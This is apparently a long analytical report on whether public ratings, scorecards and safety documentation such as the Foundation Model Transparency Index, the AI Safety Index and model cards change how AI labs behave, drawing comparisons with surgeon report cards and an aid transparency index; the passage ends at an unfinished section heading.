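In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on coronary bypass surgery, which showed how many patients died at each hospital or under each surgeon. Surgeons could improve their figures by operating better or by avoiding patients who were likely to die.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 fairly healthy patients, of whom 1% die, and 20 very sick ones, of whom 10% die. The overall death rate is 2.8%. If the surgeon turns away the very sick patients, the rate falls to 1%, even though the surgery is no better. The states adjusted their figures for patients' known risks, but a surgeon who examines a patient can notice dangers that aren't in the official records.

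*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared the two states with the rest of the country. It included heart patients who never had the operation, so surgeons could not improve the results by choosing whom to treat.

Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. A larger share of sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases, according to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*. But doctors also gave healthier patients more bypass operations instead of other treatments. Overall, costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially for sicker patients.

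A lab has even more control over its results than a surgeon does, because it largely chooses which tests to run on its own model. If raters mark it down for every bad result, it can improve its rating by dropping the tests it expects to go badly.

### Aid agencies with transparency scores

The Aid Transparency Index is probably the closest match to a rating of AI labs. Publish What You Fund, a small British charity, uses it to score and rank foreign aid agencies. The charity has no legal power over these agencies, many of which belong to powerful governments. The 2020 edition scored 47 donors on 35 indicators (Weaver, 2020, *The promise – and pitfalls – of the Aid Transparency Index*).

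*A Race to the Top?* (Honig and Weaver, 2019) compared donors' transparency before and after the charity began to rate them, and also drew on interviews with people who work in aid. It found that the index influenced donors, some far more than others. The index mainly influenced officials inside the agencies, who learned from the ratings, came to see openness as part of doing their job well, and did not want to fall behind their peers.

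Weaver mentions interviews with 465 people in seven countries in her summary on the charity's own website, *Does the Aid Transparency Index work?* She attributes the index's authority to its independence, its clear indicators, and the charity's work with donors and outside reviewers to check each year's scores. Donors therefore knew exactly what would raise their score. The Parkinson's funder described earlier helped its researchers in the same way by sending them a list of missing items.

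But the index scores donors on what they publish, so a higher score doesn't show that their aid achieves more or that they spend money better. Greater openness may eventually improve how donors spend. In 2020 Weaver was still calling for more support so that the index could lead to better and more accountable aid.

In all four cases, organisations improved on what the raters measured. Whether anyone else benefited depended on how easily an organisation could raise its score without doing what the raters wanted. A factory has few ways to lower its emissions figure except to pollute less or misreport, but a surgeon can raise a score by avoiding sicker patients. A rating of system cards would probably make labs publish more, as the aid index did with donors. A rating based on labs' own test results carries the same risk as the surgeons' report cards, which is that labs could raise their scores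 without making their models safer.

### Who could make a lab care

Restaurants cared about their grades because passing customers could see them. For an AI lab, the audiences that could matter are its staff and recruits, business customers, investors, governments and rival labs.

The clearest evidence concerns staff. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they felt that OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and that most of the early staff came from the AI safety community. The researcher Jacob Coxon joined the company in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI, which draws on his interview with the Wall Street Journal.

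Coxon resigned publicly on 9 September over fears that AI could cause human extinction. He told the Journal that the safety work at Anthropic was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving forward. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the following days. A reputation for safety can attract staff, but those who stop believing in it can embarrass the company when they leave. However, one researcher and a group of founders are weak evidence about a company that now has more than 5,000 employees, many of whom may have joined for the pay or the technology. A survey of people who had offers from several labs would be much better.

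For business customers, the evidence is weaker and partly points the other way. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of its American rivals in June, largely because of its early focus on business customers, but that doesn't mean those customers chose it for its safety record. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) lists unpopular models, a strong new model from OpenAI, and problems over data retention with Fable among the reasons revenue growth slowed in the third quarter. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for safety monitoring, so a safety measure may have cost it some sales.

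When Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November, it warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors still bought more than $81 billion of shares, in the largest initial public offering ever. The sale alone doesn't show whether they trusted the company to manage the danger or ignored the warning and looked at its growth.

The prospectus suggests what Anthropic thought investors wanted to hear. Mowshowitz reads it as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. By his account, the core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and the company says it will lose to rivals without it.

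Shareholders who did care about safety would have little direct power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a special share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. An independent trust generally elects a majority of the board. Ordinary shareholders can lower the share price by selling, but Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count. A low price would hurt more once the company needs to raise money again. Mowshowitz expects it to need more computing power than the roughly $800 billion worth it has already committed to buy.

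The US government has punished a company for a position it took on safety. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, which could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August, a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic and ruled that the government had retaliated illegally, but in September a divided appeals court upheld the label. Anthropic has warned that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, however the courts rule (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

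This dispute shows that a lab can lose a very large customer by sticking to a limit. It was about how the government could use the models, though, so it doesn't show that officials would punish a careful release or a candid system card. Labs have already loosened other limits. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, according to reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies.

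Rival labs are the audience that matters most to Anthropic's stated purpose. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top", in which labs compete on safety. If this worked, a lab would adopt a stricter practice because a competitor had won credit for it. The military reversals look more like a race in the other direction. Anthropic is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but Mowshowitz reads its prospectus to mean that it won't slow down unless the whole industry does. Labs may still imitate each other in quieter ways, such as in how they write system cards, but that would not show that they compete on conduct.

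### "Not a safe AI company"

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* with a broad group of critics and published it on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement declared that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and urged readers to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power".

The organisers made three charges, as Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports:

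- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage.
- It weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, when it dropped its commitments to pause on its own.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The signatories accepted that rival labs are in the same race, but they singled out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company and, in their view, uses that reputation to win over investors, staff and the public. Their statement was therefore an attempt to take away prestige they thought Anthropic had not earned.

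Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus supports the first charge. The third is less clear, because the statement and the accompanying announcement, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), describe the lobbying differently. The signatories accuse Anthropic of seeking "self-serving regulation", while the organisers complain in the announcement that it weakened safety bills. People who want strict AI laws and people who fear that such laws protect big companies could both have reasons to sign.

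Many people signed, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports about 430 signatories by the evening of 19 November, and *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 by 24 November. A few had commercial interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI and now runs another AI company.

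Anthropic's spokesperson responded to the wider criticism in Nolan's article ten days later. Besides describing the race to the top, the spokesperson said the company remained "true to our vision" of putting safety and humans at the center. This general defence doesn't address any of the three charges.

The statement had no obvious effect on the share sale. Anthropic sold its shares at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and it ended its first day of trading worth about $1.76 trillion. By 28 November its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion, but newly listed shares often swing widely, and the timing doesn't show whether the statement contributed to the fall. Large investors usually place their orders before trading starts, so a statement published one day before then could attract a lot of publicity but gave them little time to reconsider.

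If it does have an effect, it is more likely to affect hiring. Anthropic drew its early staff from the community that some of the signatories belong to, and several prominent people in that community had already turned against the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the lab "most likely" to get everyone killed. Any change in who applies or resigns would take months to appear and be hard to separate from the effects of Coxon's resignation and the share sale.

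The statement also differs from the ratings that worked. The aid index gave donors a list of things to fix, and the polluters that improved most were those that could do so cheaply. Anthropic could answer the second charge by restoring its commitment to pause, but to answer the first it would have to give up what it has told investors it needs to survive. The signatories did not say what the company would have to do to regain its reputation, and they could hardly have agreed on it, since some want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up.

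Criticism of this kind also falls hardest on labs that claim to be careful. Nobody can accuse a lab of breaking a promise to pause if it never made one. It is fair to withdraw credit that a company hasn't earned, just as a journal should withdraw an unearned badge. But if critics judge only the labs that make safety promises, a lab can most easily avoid criticism by promising less.

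## Scorecards that grade AI companies

A scorecard is a public rating or ranking of companies by an outside body. It can judge every leading AI lab on the same criteria, whatever each has promised. Two scorecards for AI companies have appeared often enough to compare editions. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose, and the AI Safety Index gives them letter grades for safety.

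### One hundred yes-or-no questions

Researchers from Stanford and other universities launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023. It scores each company on its flagship foundation model, a large general-purpose model that people adapt to many tasks. There are 100 indicators, each worth one point. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides them into 34 on what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 on the model itself, including its risks and release, and 36 on what happens once people are using it.

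Companies can write a report on their own practices, and the researchers write one for some of those that don't. Two researchers score each answer separately and settle any disagreements. The company then sees its draft score and has a week to make a first response, which often leads to weeks of emails and meetings. In 2025 companies corrected, clarified or added to their answers on an average of 19 indicators. The average score rose by almost 10 points to 41, so companies earned nearly a quarter of their points after seeing a draft. Some of those points came from correcting the researchers' mistakes, but companies also learned what was missing in time to supply it, as the Parkinson's researchers did.

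The index rewards disclosure, which does not always mean a safer release. Seven of the 13 companies scored in 2025 got the point for disclosing the stages of a model's release, which does not depend on how long the stages last. Google got it for stating that it "may start with testing internally" before widening access. Another indicator gives a point for open weights, although publishing them at the start rules out a staged release.

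### Why scores rose in 2024 and fell in 2025

For the first edition, the researchers scored ten companies on what they had already made public, and the average was 37. In May 2024 they used the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports. Fourteen did, and the average rose to 58.

This is close to an experiment, because the questions stayed the same and the companies knew they were about to be scored. There was no control group, and part of the rise in scores came from the new method, which let companies point to public information that outsiders had overlooked. But companies also disclosed previously unpublished information, on 16.6 indicators on average, in reports written for the index, so the index very probably caused the disclosure. Evidence this direct is rare for the rewards discussed so far.

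The new information varied in value. Several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their models, but others gained points by explaining that they had not paid people to create training data. Some of the original indicators were also easy to meet, and a company could get credit for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation".

The companies with the lowest scores in 2023 improved the most, as the worst-rated polluters had done.

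| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| *Average of these six* | *36* | *54* | *43* |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| *Average of all nine* | – | *55* | *49* |

In December 2025 the overall average fell from 58 to 41. About 11 of those 17 points came from a change in the companies scored. The five companies that left the index had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only 6 points.

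The researchers had rewritten the test, so even those 6 points don't measure a loss of openness. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and many of the rest became stricter. Anthropic and Mistral also stopped writing their own reports, which tends to lower a score. Among the seven companies that wrote reports in both years, the average slipped from 56 to 54. IBM and Writer gained a combined 47 points, while the other five lost a combined 60.

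The best evidence of a real decline comes from individual answers. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (fragments of text) but gave no figure for the next model. Meta described which behaviours it restricted in Llama 2 but did not do so for Llama 4, which came without a technical report. So some companies did become more secretive, though it is unclear how much this lowered their scores. AI21's case also shows that a company can answer a question once for the sake of a score and then not answer it for its next model.

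Companies also became less willing to take part. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30% (seven of 23), according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford CRFM, the centre behind the index. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer.

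Refusing to write a report was a sensible choice for many companies, because ten of the 16 that did not write one received no score. The researchers scored only the six they considered most important. Those six averaged 25, compared with 54 for companies that wrote their own reports. Some of that gap reflects information only the company could have supplied, and some probably reflects companies that would have disclosed little anyway.

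Companies may find it harder to avoid being scored as it becomes cheaper to write a report without their help. Wan and colleagues used an AI agent to search for public information on the six companies. On average, the agent found useful material that the human team had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed material that the team had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material that looked convincing, so experts still had to check its work.

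### What IBM had to gain

IBM's 95 is the index's highest score ever. The company earned all 34 points for what went into its model, and six points that no other company earned. For example, it revealed that building its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. It was also the only company to publish enough for outsiders to rerun its tests for risks. Almost all its answers follow the format of the researchers' samples, which suggests that IBM worked hard to meet the criteria.

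IBM sells Granite to other businesses. A business that builds a model into its own product takes on some of the model's risks, so it may want to know whether the training data was pirated or how the developer tested for bias. IBM makes this point in its advertising, and a high transparency score supports the sales pitch. IBM probably also had less to lose from disclosure, because few details of a small model that cost $10 million would help a rival at the frontier.

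Four of the companies graded in 2025, including the top three, sell mainly to businesses. They averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. But four companies are a very small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39. One company declined to take part, saying this sort of transparency was not appropriate for a firm with business customers.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and less on industry-wide incentives. IBM's case suggests a slightly different reading, in which incentives may matter a great deal but vary by company, and most frontier labs have less reason than IBM to be open and more reason to be secretive.

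The five graded members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier labs, all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the bottom of the table but see little benefit in reaching the top. The scores may also be close because the labs keep similar information secret. Google argued that figures on computing power could help competitors and "bad actors" reconstruct its methods, and Anthropic cited competition and intellectual property on 27 indicators. Companies that can offer such excuses face less stigma for a low score.

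Twelve of the 13 companies reported test results on what their models could do, but only four reported results on risk when they released the model.

### Letter grades for safety

The AI Safety Index covers far more of what labs do about danger. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, publishes it about twice a year. The July 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains:

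- **Risk assessment:** tests for dangerous abilities, and outsiders' access to the model before release.
- **Current harms:** results on safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- **Safety frameworks:** how the lab's published policy identifies, measures and controls risks.
- **Existential safety:** plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
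- **Governance and accountability:** the company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing:** openness about models and incidents, voluntary commitments, and lobbying.

The institute's staff collect public evidence and send each company a survey. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and grade the domains they know about. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades for each domain and then averages the six domain scores. An A is worth 4.0, a C is worth 2.0 and an F is worth zero.

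| Company | Late 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D− | D | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F | 0.47 |
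| Mistral | – | – | – | F | 0.33 |

Nearly every company graded more than once by the end of 2025 finished that year with a higher grade than its first. In July 2026, Meta's grade rose, four other companies' grades fell, and three stayed the same. The highest grade any company has received is a C+.

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, and its grade appears as a C in one place in the institute's own report and a C+ in another. The July 2026 edition was also harder in one respect, because it added indicators for serious incidents and military use. The reviewers cited real harms when they marked companies down, including the mass generation of sexual images of children with xAI's Grok. xAI got an F for current harms, and its worse grade seems to reflect events as well as the change in criteria.

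The two indexes can rate the same company very differently. In December 2025, OpenAI scored 35 on transparency and DeepSeek 32, but on safety OpenAI got a C+ and DeepSeek a D. DeepSeek had published its model's weights and some details of how it trained the model, which earns points on the transparency index but counts for little on the safety index. IBM, which scored highest on transparency, isn't in the safety index because the institute grades companies at or near the frontier.

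### Did a grade change what any company did?

The most promising example concerns published whistleblowing policies, which tell employees how to report a danger inside the company and what protection they will have. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute complained in its *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) that only OpenAI had published its full policy, and only after the press revealed its restrictive agreements with departing staff. OpenAI's policy dates from October 2024, before the first edition of the index, so no grade could have prompted it.

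Anthropic was one of the companies criticised. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), the company said in its answers to the institute's next survey that it planned to share more "in the near future". In December 2025 it published a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. This sequence would be expected if the index had worked.

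But two other pressures came in the same five months. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports insiders at AI companies, began a campaign with more than 35 signatories to get the companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. California's SB 53, which gives whistleblowers new protection, became law in September and took effect about two weeks after Anthropic published its policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first major AI company to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That seems too generous given that the law was about to take effect, although Anthropic had supported it.

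The index may still have helped indirectly. The campaign's appeal, *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, used the institute's findings to show which companies had published none. A scorecard can give campaigners, journalists and employees a comparison that would take them weeks to assemble themselves.

Six of the seven companies graded in July 2025 were criticized for not publishing a whistleblowing policy. A year later, Anthropic was the only one of the six that had published one, though Meta and Google DeepMind had disclosed parts of their arrangements. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one unnamed AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign. A low grade was clearly not enough by itself to make a company publish its policy, since Anthropic already had the highest grade.

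OpenAI later updated its own policy, and The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* presents the update as a response to Anthropic's. If that is right, competition between labs led OpenAI to improve its policy when neither law nor scandal required it to. However, Anthropic's policy covers only breaches of its safety framework, and publishing a policy doesn't show that employees can safely use it. The institute's reviewers found that several companies, including OpenAI, had treated whistleblowers worse than their policies promised.

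Meta's improvement is harder to credit to the index. It published its first safety framework in February 2025, after getting an F in late 2024, but months before that grade it had promised at an international summit in Seoul to publish one by then. Its rise from sixth to fourth place in July 2026 followed a fuller framework and a change of leadership. Meta published that framework as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, when several other labs published theirs. It gained one of those two places because xAI fell.

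The case that the transparency index influenced companies is somewhat stronger on security. A study of the labs' voluntary commitments to the White House found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they protect their models' weights from theft. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the index disclosed their measures, and Wan and colleagues say the index prompted some of them to do so. The two lists of companies differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The disclosures also don't show that any model became harder to steal.

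In all these cases, companies published something that took fairly little effort to write. There is much less sign that grades affect expensive decisions. The institute has complained since earlier editions of the index that labs rarely state their danger thresholds in numbers, and in July 2026 they still rarely did. The four leading American labs, including the three highest-ranked, had also weakened their commitments to pause. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) focused mainly on that retreat, so the index did at least bring it publicity.

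The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists ways each company could raise its score "with relatively modest effort". The institute asks Anthropic to restore its commitment to pause, and OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule their safety advisers. Donors in the aid index could gain points by publishing another spreadsheet, but these changes would limit what a lab's executives can do in a crisis, and a slightly better letter grade is a small reward for that.

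### SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, rates only the labs' published safety frameworks. It checks whether a lab looks for risks systematically, sets measurable thresholds for them, has a plan for reducing them, and gives someone clear responsibility. This narrower focus makes the ratings more detailed, but a lab could score well on its framework and then not follow it.

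AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who assessed what leading labs were doing to prevent catastrophes. He ran a second site that examined the labs' claims about the safety of their models. As of July 2026, neither site had been updated since September 2025. A scorecard run by one person can be quick and blunt, but labs have less reason to worry about their grades if they doubt the scorecard will be updated.

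The Future of Life Institute draws on both projects for its larger index. It uses SaferAI's indicators and much of SaferAI's evidence on frameworks, and it relies partly on Stein-Perlman's records of the labs' safety research. Its own reviewers do the grading. This reuse saves work and extends the smaller projects' influence, but because the scorecards share some evidence, agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks.

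### Objections and replies

Some critics may distrust the safety index because the institute campaigns on the issues it grades. Companies can get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement it organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company that disagrees with the institute about superintelligence could reasonably object to losing credit for that. Two of the seven reviewers, David Krueger and Sneha Revanur, founded groups concerned with AI.

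The institute replies that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that the reviewers alone decide the grades. The results also don't simply follow the opinions of the institute's leaders. Its chair, Max Tegmark, signed the November statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" four months after the index ranked Anthropic first. A company can be unsafe and still rank first if the others are worse, but a rater who wanted to harm Anthropic would be unlikely to have ranked it first.

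The transparency index has potential conflicts of interest too. Percy Liang, one of its researchers, co-founded the AI company Together AI, and another, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team disclosed both facts and said that it had settled the scores before Klyman moved and that a colleague had reviewed his work.

The safety index lets each reviewer decide how much each factor counts within a domain, so two reviewers could agree on every fact and still give different grades. The institute accepts this loss of consistency so that experts can emphasise what they consider most critical. It also keeps individual grades confidential, which may help reviewers to be frank but prevents readers from seeing how much reviewers disagreed.

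Weighting the six domains equally is also a choice. If existential safety made up half the grade and the other five domains shared the rest, Anthropic's score, calculated from the published letter grades, would fall from 2.66 to about 2.05, OpenAI's from 2.28 to about 1.8, and Google DeepMind's from 2.01 to about 1.6. Their order would stay the same, so the ranking at the top depends less on the weighting than the scores do.

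The transparency index avoids relying on reviewers' discretion by making every indicator worth one point. One odd result is that a company earns as much for disclosing how much water it used in training as for publishing its tests of the model's risks. However, readers can see the score on each indicator and recalculate the total with weights they prefer.

The most serious objection to scorecards is that they give credit for documents, so a lab could raise several of its grades by writing better ones without making its practices safer. The Future of Life Institute admits that it can't independently verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are true. It also says it often can't tell poor safety practices from good ones that a company keeps secret.

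The institute can reply that its reviewers also considered lawsuits, press investigations and outside benchmarks, which companies don't write themselves. The reviewers judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. Such evidence helps with failures that become public, but a lab's internal tests and release decisions mostly stay private.

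Raters can also test the models directly. A tracker published in December 2026 compares how leading models behave when they carry out tasks on their own, as agents. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences, with open-weight models doing worst. A lab can't improve its result by rewriting its system card, although it could train a model to do well on the particular tests. Outsiders can usually test only models that are already available, so a bad result tends to come after the release it might have changed.

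## Safety documentation

Scorecards give labs credit for much of what they write in their system cards. System cards grew out of the much shorter model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed in 2018 and presented at a conference in 2019. A model card summarised how developers had trained and tested a model, what they meant it for, and where it was likely to fail. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), Meta later argued that risk depends on the whole product and not just the model inside it, and formalised the system card. In practice the two kinds of document overlap, and people often call both "model cards", as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes.

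Political pledges then turned safety reporting from a good habit into an expectation. In July 2023, Google and other leading companies promised the White House they would publish a safety report with every major model more powerful than existing ones. Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

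The documents have become far longer. In 2022 the average model card on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, had 191 words. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has about 28,000, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns labs' cards into trading cards. The two figures describe very different kinds of model. Some of the extra length is also defensive. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) remarks that a lot of unsurprising material has to be in a system card "in case something goes wrong".

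### What developers document by choice

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models uploaded to Hugging Face by October 2022. The site encouraged developers to write model cards, and 32,111 of the models (43%) had one. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

| Part of the card | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
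|---|---|---|
| Training | 74% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2% | 9% |
| Average length | 191 words | 521 words |

Most developers explained how they had built their models but not where the models failed, and the share of model cards with a limitations section was falling.

Sections on environmental impact were becoming more common in model cards, mainly because two tools that build models also write part of the card automatically. These tools supplied the text in 542 of the 639 cards with such a section. The other 97 made up 0.3% of all cards. Automating the work seems to have done more to increase the number of these sections than encouragement did.

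If fuller model cards brought more users, developers of open models would have a reason to write them even without a badge. To test whether cards increase downloads, Liang and colleagues added detailed ones to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. They compared downloads in the three weeks before and after the change, and used 92 similar models as a control group.

Downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 48%) for the 16 models in the second batch, but by 2% for the 26 models in the first, about the same as in the control group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But they uploaded the batches only a week apart, so the holiday fell within the three weeks after each upload, and it should have affected the control group too. Better cards may attract users, but a result from 16 models is weak evidence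 that they do.

A Hugging Face employee wrote each of these cards in about 40 minutes, which left no time for new safety tests. Any extra downloads therefore came from a better description of the same model.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that by January 2026, 498 of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face had a model card, and 376 (75%) included fields specific to safety. A badge for just having a card would therefore have the same problem as the open data badge in 2019.

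Among these 500 models, popularity did not predict how much a card covered safety and other governance topics. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google, for example, contained more safety terms than those for Alibaba's Qwen models. Chae and colleagues counted keywords, so a vague warning that a model "may generate harmful content" could raise a card's score as much as a test result. They looked only at the top 500, so they may have missed a difference between popular and obscure models. Still, there is little sign that users of the most popular models choose them for their safety documentation.

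### Checklists and impact statements at conferences

AI conferences have more power over researchers than a website has over developers, because researchers need conferences to publish their work. In 2019 NeurIPS, a leading conference, began requiring authors to fill in a reproducibility checklist with each paper.

Many authors avoided the harder questions by answering that they did not apply. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that authors ticked that they had clearly defined their measures for 87% of papers, but for 36% they said that error bars, which show how uncertain a result is, did not apply. Only 9% of submissions were mainly about theory, so many of the 36% probably did report experiments. When the organisers asked whether the answers had been useful for evaluating a paper, 34% of responses were yes.

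A similar checklist for research on language processing got a better reception. Most reviewers called it useful, and a comparison with earlier papers suggests that authors may have begun to report more, according to *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023). Authors reported releasing their code for only about half of submissions. Authors filled in both checklists themselves, so the answers show what they were willing to claim, not whether they ran better experiments.

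In 2020 NeurIPS also required authors to write a statement about their work's broader impact on society. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and the organisers gave little guidance on how to write it, as *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) points out. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) collected 1,898 statements. An analysis of 300 of them found that authors differed in how specific they were and in whether they expected benefits or harms. The statements alone don't show whether writing one changed anyone's research. NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021 and put questions about social impact into its checklist instead.

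### Late and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a system card. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and criticized the announcement for not mentioning safety. On 2 April Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn reported on 9 April that Google still had not published it.

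Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after launching the model. The card gives ability scores for the model and five rivals, but it reports safety results only as changes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, the model broke Google's content rules 3.6 percentage points less often on written requests, which could mean a fall from 4% to 0.4% or from 40% to 36.4%. Google also listed tests under its safety framework but gave no results, promising a separate report.

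Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He thought its lateness and gaps suggested that Google had not finished its safety tests before releasing the model. He acknowledged that Google might instead have finished the tests but now be withholding results until a model was available to everyone (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google denied breaking its commitments. Outsiders could not tell from the late card whether the tests had also been late.

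Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, dates the current version of the card to 27 June. A longer report also seems to have appeared in late June, three months after the launch.

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and to name its outside testers. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google had earlier refused to confirm this testing.

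The criticism therefore seems to have led Google to disclose one new fact, five months after the launch. It may also have led Google to publish the first card sooner, but most of the coverage appeared after Google had said the card was coming.

Other companies besides Google fell short that spring. OpenAI published the card for Deep Research weeks late, and critics found Meta's card for Llama 4 about as thin as Google's. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model", but advertised it as more capable than GPT-4o, which it had evaluated for safety.

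OpenAI's excuse resembles the researchers' claim that error bars did not apply to them. Google had a similar excuse, since it tied its full report to the final version of a model that the public was already using as a "preview". A badge for timely cards would have to rule out both excuses. Its rules could count a model as released on the day the public first gets access, as the lawmakers asked, and have someone other than the lab decide which models need a card.

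### Why labs test some things and not others

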